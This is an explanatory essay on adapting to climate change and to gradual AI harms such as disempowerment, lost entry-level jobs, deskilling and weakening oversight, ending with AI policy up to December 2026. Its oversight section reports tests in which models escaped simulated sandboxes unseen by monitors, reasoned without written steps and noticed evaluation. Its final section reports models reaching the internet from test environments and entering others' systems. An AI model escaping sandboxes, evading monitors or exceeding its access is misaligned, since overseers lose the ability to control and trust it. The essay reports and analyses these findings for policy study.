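The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2009 that adaptation had been a taboo subject among environmentalists, who feared that discussing it would weaken efforts to stop climate change. Psychologists call this suspected effect risk compensation, meaning that people who feel protected take less care. But talking about flood walls may instead make flooding seem more real, and so increase support for efforts to stop climate change.

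In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), Carrico, Truelove and colleagues tested both ideas by showing Americans a news article about an irrigation technology. Different versions presented it as a way to save water, reduce emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither found that reading about adaptation reduced support for prevention.

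Urban and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, ran five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries. They found no evidence of risk compensation. They found weak evidence that thinking about adaptation first made people more inclined to cut emissions, an effect that appeared in only two of the five experiments.

The most positive result comes from Norway. In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) randomly assigned 513 vegetable and potato farmers to three groups. One group watched a 90-second video on how cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, could help their own farms cope with climate change. Another watched a video on how the same crops could help limit climate change, and a control group watched no video. The researchers then asked the farmers about a national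 agreement to cut farm emissions.

| Group | Supported the agreement | Later applied for a cover crop subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation video | 75% | 15.6% |
| Prevention video | 66% | 16.8% |
| No video | 54% | 15.4% |

Only the difference between the adaptation group and the control group was statistically significant, and part of it may not be due to the video. On a seven-point scale, average support after the videos was 4.92 in the adaptation group and 4.47 in the control group. But before the videos, average support for a closely related agreement was already 4.8 and 4.5. That earlier gap was small enough to be chance, but it was about two-thirds as large as the later one. The video also did not change what the farmers did. About half said they intended to apply for the subsidy, and 16% applied.

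Together these studies make it unlikely that hearing about adaptation turns the public against prevention. The evidence that it increases support for prevention is much weaker. All the experiments were short, and cover crops serve both adaptation and prevention, so the Norwegian farmers never had to choose between them.

Governments have limited money and time, so they do have to choose between prevention and adaptation. Nierenberg's committee set aside the question of cutting emissions because its members had agreed what to study, not because a message about adaptation had confused them. As a result, their 1983 report gave readers little information about prevention. Survey experiments cannot detect this kind of displacement.

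Adaptation may also be politically easier than cutting emissions. Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe*, surveyed 27,910 people in nine countries and found slightly more support for specific adaptation policies than for specific measures to cut emissions. Opinions on adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought it would work, while opinions on cutting emissions depended more on cost and party politics.

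As in the earlier worked example, a government with good defences can reasonably spend less on prevention. But it is a mistake to cut spending on prevention because of defences it hasn't built or tested.

The physical case for both cutting emissions and adapting is stronger than the psychological one. If cutting emissions slowed the sea's rise from 8 millimetres a year to 4, the 16-centimetre margin would last 40 years instead of 20, giving planners more time to build and to correct mistakes. The London School of Economics also describes deep emission cuts as indispensable for keeping adaptation feasible.

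### When adaptation can replace prevention

Governments often handle airport noise mainly through adaptation. The noise is worst in a known area, insulation reduces it inside people's homes, and airports can pay for the work. Noise does not accumulate, so if the insulation proves inadequate, the authorities can still add more or restrict flights. Insulation doesn't make residents' gardens quieter, so the remedy is incomplete, but the remaining damage has a limit.

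Adaptation can replace prevention when it would keep damage tolerable across the whole plausible range of harm and people can put the measures in place before serious damage begins. The people at risk must also be able to afford the measures, or someone else must pay. If the harm accumulates, the measures must keep working as it grows, at a cost society can sustain.

Leaded petrol failed these tests because nobody could supply every child with clean air and the damage to their brains was permanent. Climate change passes them in some places for some time. London can raise its flood walls, but people on a low-lying island may have nowhere to retreat to. In such cases adaptation can only supplement prevention, by reducing the damage that is already unavoidable while governments act on the source.

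## Warnings of gradual harm from advanced AI

Researchers who expect gradual harm from advanced AI have no measure of the danger as good as the tide gauge that London's flood planners use. A few statistics are moving in the direction these researchers predicted, but each also moves for other reasons.

### How gradual AI harms differ from sudden ones

Many warnings about AI concern events that would be obvious once they had happened, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus or an AI system seizing control of vital infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower route, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society until one more shock becomes a catastrophe. Because no single system is at fault, much of the remedy, according to the paper, will probably be adaptation, which means managing how society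 takes up AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

Researchers have proposed four main candidates for gradual harm.

| Harm | What builds up | Why people may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human influence | Work and decisions that no longer need people | The economy may be growing |
| Falling demand for labour | Jobs that employers never advertise | Few people lose a job they already have |
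| Loss of skill | Practice that people have missed | The work stays good while the AI is available |
| Weaker oversight | AI behaviour that nobody can check | Monitors raise no alarm |

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to take it. People now influence economies, governments and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. A company has to pay workers, and a state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep their goodwill. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

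AI that did most work better and more cheaply would remove the need for people to do it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and producers would give less weight to what consumers wanted. The damage could begin before AI was able to do the work, because firms and students would stop investing in skills for jobs they expected it to take over.

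The paper's closest existing example for governments is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders today, a check on governments that would disappear if machines did their jobs. In culture, the spread of ruinous beliefs has usually been limited because communities that adopted them tended to fail. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs whatever happened to the people who held them.

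Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might at first lose influence only in relative terms, growing richer while they decided less and less. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

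### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects that even without wages, some people would still own companies and land and could have AI systems invest for them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. AI might produce most films and books, but human customers would still choose among them. Davidson therefore thinks extreme inequality among people, which he considers a serious danger, is more likely than everyone losing power. If developers can make AI reliably do what people intend, he thinks all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims.

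Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments can't. They add that customers' tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of that culture helps shape those tastes. People can also keep formal control after losing real power. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

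Much of this dispute depends on whether people with good AI advisers could agree to stop a harmful competition. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors calls this the main open question. Diplomats with such advisers might end an arms race or find new ways to threaten each other.

For a government weighing the warning, the two sides are closer than they appear. Both think that most people, a group that includes nearly all voters, could lose much of their influence. They disagree mainly about whether the last few owners and officials would lose theirs too.

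Davidson also argues that a gradual problem can wait, since people will understand it better once it begins and will have AI to help them solve it. Schelling's panel made much the same argument about carbon dioxide in 1980. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here only means slower than a sudden takeover, and could still mean a few years. Disempowerment would also make it harder to respond by reducing voters' leverage every year, whereas ozone loss did not make voters or ministries less able to act between 1974 and 1987.

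The argument holds only if AI replaces people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies and armies still needed people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Jobs and pay

If AI were replacing workers throughout the economy, the labour share (the part of business income that goes to pay and benefits) should fall. In the United States it is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported the lowest figure since 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also reported the next quarter's figure, 53.0%, as the lowest on record, so the bureau had presumably revised the earlier figure upwards.

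Most of the fall in US workers' share of income came too early for AI to explain it. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Roughly seven to ten of the eleven points lost since 2000 had therefore gone before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker bargaining power, older technology and globalisation. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), says even the latest productivity gains largely predate the AI boom, and credits them to ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

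The labour share is a poor measure of disempowerment because many things besides AI affect it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's own share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Factors other than AI would affect these figures much less.

Payroll records offer better evidence about particular groups of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. It compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed occupations. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, it found that employment in the exposed group had fallen by 16% relative to the other. Employment of experienced workers had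 held steady.

The researchers' August 2026 revision put the gap at 19%, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grown by 10% in the rest, so nearly half of the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81) reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and pay changed less than employment.

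Other causes could explain part of this. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or adjust for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. It also reports that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. National surveys also show smaller gaps than ADP's records. The researchers call their results descriptive. AI fits the timing and the pattern across ages better than interest rates do, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19% it caused.

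Overall employment hardly differs between the jobs most and least exposed to AI, as one would expect of a delayed harm. A firm that stops hiring beginners loses nothing at first. If it takes ten years to train a senior engineer, a hiring gap that opened in 2023 will become a shortage of senior engineers in about 2033. AI may be able to do the senior work by then, but fewer people will be able to tell whether it has done it well.

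### Skills

People keep a skill by practicing it, and they can lose it when AI does the work for them. To detect that loss, researchers have to see how people perform without the AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. It covers only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

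*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students were learning something new, so the Polish study comes closer to testing whether people lose skills they already have.

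### Oversight

Developers supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, by monitoring their actions and reading the reasoning they write as they work. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *Loss of Oversight* that both methods could weaken. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based the warning partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December, the institute published measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

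*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take six minutes. This matters because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect steps the model doesn't write down.

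In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer model, which AISI did not identify, was 32%.

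The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This measure also makes it hard to compare models that refuse at different rates. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The test therefore shows what a model can do when instructed, but doesn't estimate how often models do it in ordinary use. Such behaviour is also getting harder to measure, because in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated.

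Greater ability only partly explains why models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's study of its own models found that their design, their training and the wish to save computing costs also contributed. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to supervise but costs more to run. Some of the loss of oversight therefore results from a commercial choice that developers could reverse. The study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

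Human checking of AI-written code can also weaken over time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. An AI agent gives a human reviewer its code along with its own account of what the code does, and the reviewer tends to accept that account. Over months, AI-written code and tests become the standard by which reviewers judge new work, so any consistent blind spot ends up in the tests that should catch it. The researchers used companies' public documents to identify ways checking could fail, but did not measure how often it does.

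### What experts agree on

The nearest AI equivalent of the IPCC's reports is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. This is the Collingridge dilemma on a much shorter timescale. The United Nations has also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy.

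Experts agree far more about what current systems can do than about what harm will follow. The 2026 safety report found that AI had had no effect on overall employment so far, with some signs of weaker demand for entry-level workers, but economists disagreed about how large the effects would become. Experts disagreed even more about whether people might lose control of AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports similar uncertainty about harm in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but it rose to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI. Because the estimate doubled with the wording, it is a weak basis for a threshold calculation like the one in the earlier worked example. The question also did not separate gradual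 disempowerment from a sudden takeover.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and risky uses need careful testing. They also expect many people's work to shift towards supervising AI. Their forecast leaves more time to respond, but it depends on people remaining able to supervise AI, an ability AISI worries people could lose.

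### How speed changes the problem

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By 2026, horizons on METR's software tasks were growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

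If a law took three years to pass and the trend held, the length of tasks models can do would double ten times in that period, or increase about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A bill written for models that could do one-hour tasks would then apply to models that could do 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of one person's work.

Such growth also changes the calculation of when to act. For the Thames, planners subtract a fixed margin from the danger level to find their trigger. With exponential growth, they would have to divide instead:

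trigger = threshold × 2^(−*L*/*d*),

where *L* is the time a response takes and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose that serious harm begins when AI can complete a task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. A government that needs three years should then have started when the horizon was about two hours, a point that models passed in 2025. If horizons doubled only every seven months, roughly the rate METR found in its first study, the trigger would be about 57 hours, and the government could have started much later.

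The trend could speed up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict years of progress in a few months once AI automates AI research. But a software benchmark is an uncertain guide to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common inference that METR's results mean AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

Harm also depends on how widely people use AI, which changes more slowly than what AI can do. The payroll study's estimate of the gap in young people's employment grew from 13% in its first version, in August 2025, to 16% that November and 19% in August 2026. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown about tenfold over the same year. Labour statistics may therefore give governments more warning than the capability trend suggests.

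Oversight offers less of this slack because it depends directly on what the models can do. Seven months after AISI's first warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

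## Prevention and adaptation in AI policy

Six large American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, mainly to check whether they can keep their models from hacking computers or helping people make weapons. The agreement does not cover slower harms such as lost skills or reduced hiring of beginners. A developer could do little about these harms alone, because they depend on how schools, hospitals and employers use its models.

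### From a new capability to its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides how an AI system causes harm into five steps: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a model that writes convincing fake emails to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files, then sells the files to a foreign state.

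| Intervention | What it acts on | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Which capabilities exist | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Who can use them | Offer the model only through the developer's servers and cut off abusers |
| Avoidance | Risky use | Make staff contact details harder to find; punish offenders |
| Defence | The initial harm | Teach staff to spot fake emails; restrict access to sensitive files |
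| Remedy | The wider effects | Keep false documents among the real ones |

Measures that target the development or diffusion of a technology count as prevention, while avoidance, defence and remedy count as adaptation because they leave the technology and its spread unchanged. The line between prevention and adaptation isn't sharp. For example, a law against letting AI choose military targets counts as avoidance in this scheme because the same systems remain available, although it resembles prevention.

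Bernardi and colleagues expect prevention to get harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule covering every model above a fixed level would therefore apply to more developers each year, and perhaps eventually to individuals. People who have a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards cheaply.

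This argument is strongest for capabilities that are already a few years old. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models at any one time, so governments may still be able to control them. If a developer first releases a model to a limited group, defenders can use it before attackers do. Prevention then allows more time for adaptation, just as cutting emissions allows more time to build sea walls.

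Adaptation also depends on someone noticing the harm. The paper describes a cycle in which people must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and then start again. Identifying the risk is especially hard with AI, which often contributes to harm much less directly than cigarettes or carbon dioxide do.

### Losing control of decisions

Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends any harm. Companies sell AI systems that can work unsupervised, and institutions adopt them because they seem cheaper or better than people. These systems might eventually replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders. As the systems' work becomes harder for people to check, institutions also start relying on AI auditors. The initial harm occurs when AI systems make important decisions on a large scale and nobody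 can oversee them effectively.

Some of these decisions could be terrible even if the average decision improved. Suppose that hospital staff misjudge 5% of cases and an AI misjudges 3%. If a thousand hospitals relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas their staff would have made different ones. In the worst case, systems with harmful aims would be in charge and people would be unable to remove them.

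To avoid harm, the paper suggests keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as drug companies must run trials before selling a drug. Such a rule has to bind all competitors, or those who obey it will lose business. It also needs tests that a model does not recognise as tests, and these are getting harder to design.

Defence includes requiring a person to approve important decisions, auditing decisions before anyone acts on them, and protecting whistleblowers. Human approval can easily become a formality. For example, an official who must review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

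The paper proposes that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles and that institutions share incident reports. Removing an AI is practical only while someone else can still do the job. A hospital that switched off its diagnostic AI after ten years of use would need doctors who had kept diagnosing patients themselves.

Loss of skill therefore makes harm harder both to prevent and to remedy. As a precaution, doctors could carry out, say, every tenth examination without AI. This would keep them in some practice and show the hospital each year how well they performed unaided. Patients would lose little if the AI is only slightly better than the doctors, but if it is much better, the hospital would knowingly give some of them worse care.

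### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument that September when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models.

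Casper and colleagues reply by arguing for process rules, and add that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never publicly explained why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, a bias that affects evidence of gradual harms the most. They can test a model for openly prejudiced statements in an afternoon, but studying its effect on a society may take years.

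The reply also criticizes the article for not disclosing that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties. Those ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument, but they don't refute it, because asking for strong evidence before an expensive ban is reasonable no matter who asks.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process rules, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Goals |
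|---|---|
| Knowing which systems exist | Registering models; describing their intended behaviour; reporting computing power |
| Judging the danger | Risk assessments by developers; assessments by outsiders; plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Following what happens in use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Making the evidence count | A government AI institute; access to documents; comparing developers' documents in court; protecting whistleblowers |

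By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute. None of the seven governments compared had given courts the power to check a company's safety records against those of its competitors. That power would make it harder for a company with unusually poor practices to defend itself.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani became a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept simulations, predictions and historical cases as evidence, as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This example makes prediction look easier than it is for AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than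 anyone understands AI's effects on society. The report also recommends disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which are among the fifteen goals.

They could still disagree about how much evidence a burdensome rule needs. The threshold in the earlier worked example depended on both the losses from acting early and the losses from waiting. A reporting duty imposes little burden, so a small chance of harm can justify it. A ban on a valuable product needs a much larger chance of harm, unless waiting would lead to very large losses. A single high standard of evidence for all committal policies does not account for the losses from waiting.

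The fifteen goals also leave a large gap for gradual harm, because most of them would produce documents about models. A developer can report that hospitals sent its model ten million questions, but only the hospitals can find out how well their doctors work without it. Governments would need to collect that evidence from the users of AI, through employment statistics, school exams and tests of how well people perform without AI.

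### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, distrust calculations like the one above. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but there is no comparable record or precise model for an AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

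They call their approach resilience, meaning action taken before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Three of their four groups of measures should help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government and funding research on risks
- setting up early warning systems, incident reports and defences against known dangers

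The fourth group promotes competition, partly through open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend it only cautiously.

They reject the opposite policy, which they call nonproliferation and which would keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or a ban on open models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already too widespread and that enforcement would need increasing surveillance. If everyone depended on a few models, a single flaw could also affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

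The advice to try the fourth group and stay ready to change course works for a subsidy, which a government can end, but not for an open model, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded it. The earlier reasoning about option value therefore favours delaying the release of the most capable open models, even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, go further than most on gradual harm. They consider inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the press more important than the catastrophic risks. They want stronger social safety nets, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A safety net helps people who lose work whether or not AI was the cause, so a government can strengthen it before economists agree on how much AI has contributed to the fall in young people's employment.

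### The case for slowing development

All of these adaptations take time, and slower progress in AI would provide more of it. If governments could lengthen the doubling time of models' time horizons from 3.6 months to 7.2, the horizons would grow 32-fold instead of about a thousandfold in the three years a law might take to pass.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Like Touart's proposal for leaded petrol, the ban would put the burden of proof on the maker. Gradual disempowerment is another reason to stop early, because people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to stop development later.

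In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a case for large spending on safety. He reasons that because American policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

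Giving up $5,000 a year is reasonable only if it removes the whole risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth $500 a year. The figure also depends on a probability of catastrophe that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate. But it shows that a small risk of death for everyone can justify giving up a lot of income, provided that slowing down reduces the risk.

Slowing down also delays useful medicines and other benefits, and some harms are discovered only through use. A company that slows down alone may let its competitors pass it. Two companies tried short pauses in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part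 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In response to Amodei's announcement, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, the company would have to wait more than a year to postpone them by a month. The pause may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic intended to use the time to improve its security. But postponing those capabilities long enough for new laws or retraining would require a slowdown by all the leading developers, including those in China.

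### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have relied mostly on gathering evidence, with some adaptation and a few narrow bans.

| Measure | Prevention | Adaptation | Evidence-gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on a few practices | Human oversight of high-risk uses; content labels | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
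| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| China's rules | Limits on what services may produce | Content labels; protection of minors from over-reliance | Registration, security assessments |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls on models | None | Internal checks, outside audits |
| Labour-market measures | None | Training | Questions about automation in layoff notices |

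The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, as Pala reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). The EU also banned systems that make nude images of real people without their consent. The requirement that AI-generated content carry a machine-readable label has applied to new systems since August and to older ones since 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

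The postponement also exempts more systems, because the act doesn't apply to those already on the market when the rules take effect unless their makers later change them significantly. Laura Caroli, one of the act's negotiators, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by the end of 2030. Companies thus have a reason to sell early, and the systems that employers have used longest, which will be the hardest to replace, may be exempt.

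Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the revision from the other side. She thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. That time is valuable if officials use it to learn, but the EU also gave its members until August 2027 to open the regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can test new systems under supervision. Officials may therefore have only four months to learn from the sandboxes before the first high-risk rules apply.

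California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that left a million students slightly worse at mathematics would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

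China regulates AI services more directly. Providers of many services offered to the public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, and the rules restrict political content. Unusually, China's 2023 rules on generative AI address a gradual harm, by requiring providers to prevent children from relying on these services too much.

Governments have done less about jobs. In January 2026, Britain promised AI training for 10 million workers by 2030. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state in mass layoff notices whether automation was a cause. These notices could miss most of the early damage, because firms do not have to send one when they stop hiring.

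### Who checks the developers

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to end confusion about the rules but kept the rules private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish them so that the public could oversee the reviewers and Congress could draw on the rules when drafting a law.

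On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee these controls. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

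The companies have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The order is odd, since the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, so the results may be hard to compare.

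An outside auditor's usefulness depends largely on who controls publication. The best current arrangements are much better than Ethyl's right to approve the US Bureau of Mines' papers on leaded petrol. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors and can also ask them to delay publication. The accord requires auditors to report to the company's board, but this does not by itself inform anyone outside the company.

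Government institutes can run the same tests on models from several companies. Britain's AISI does this, and its repeated measurements of how well people can monitor AI are the nearest equivalent to Denmark's records of resistant bacteria. But it needs the companies' cooperation, and Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had not received access to the most advanced models before their release, partly because the companies found it hard to deal with institutes in several countries.

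### What warning events change

The accord's promise to stop models from hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. These were focusing events in Birkland's sense, and governments and companies responded within months.

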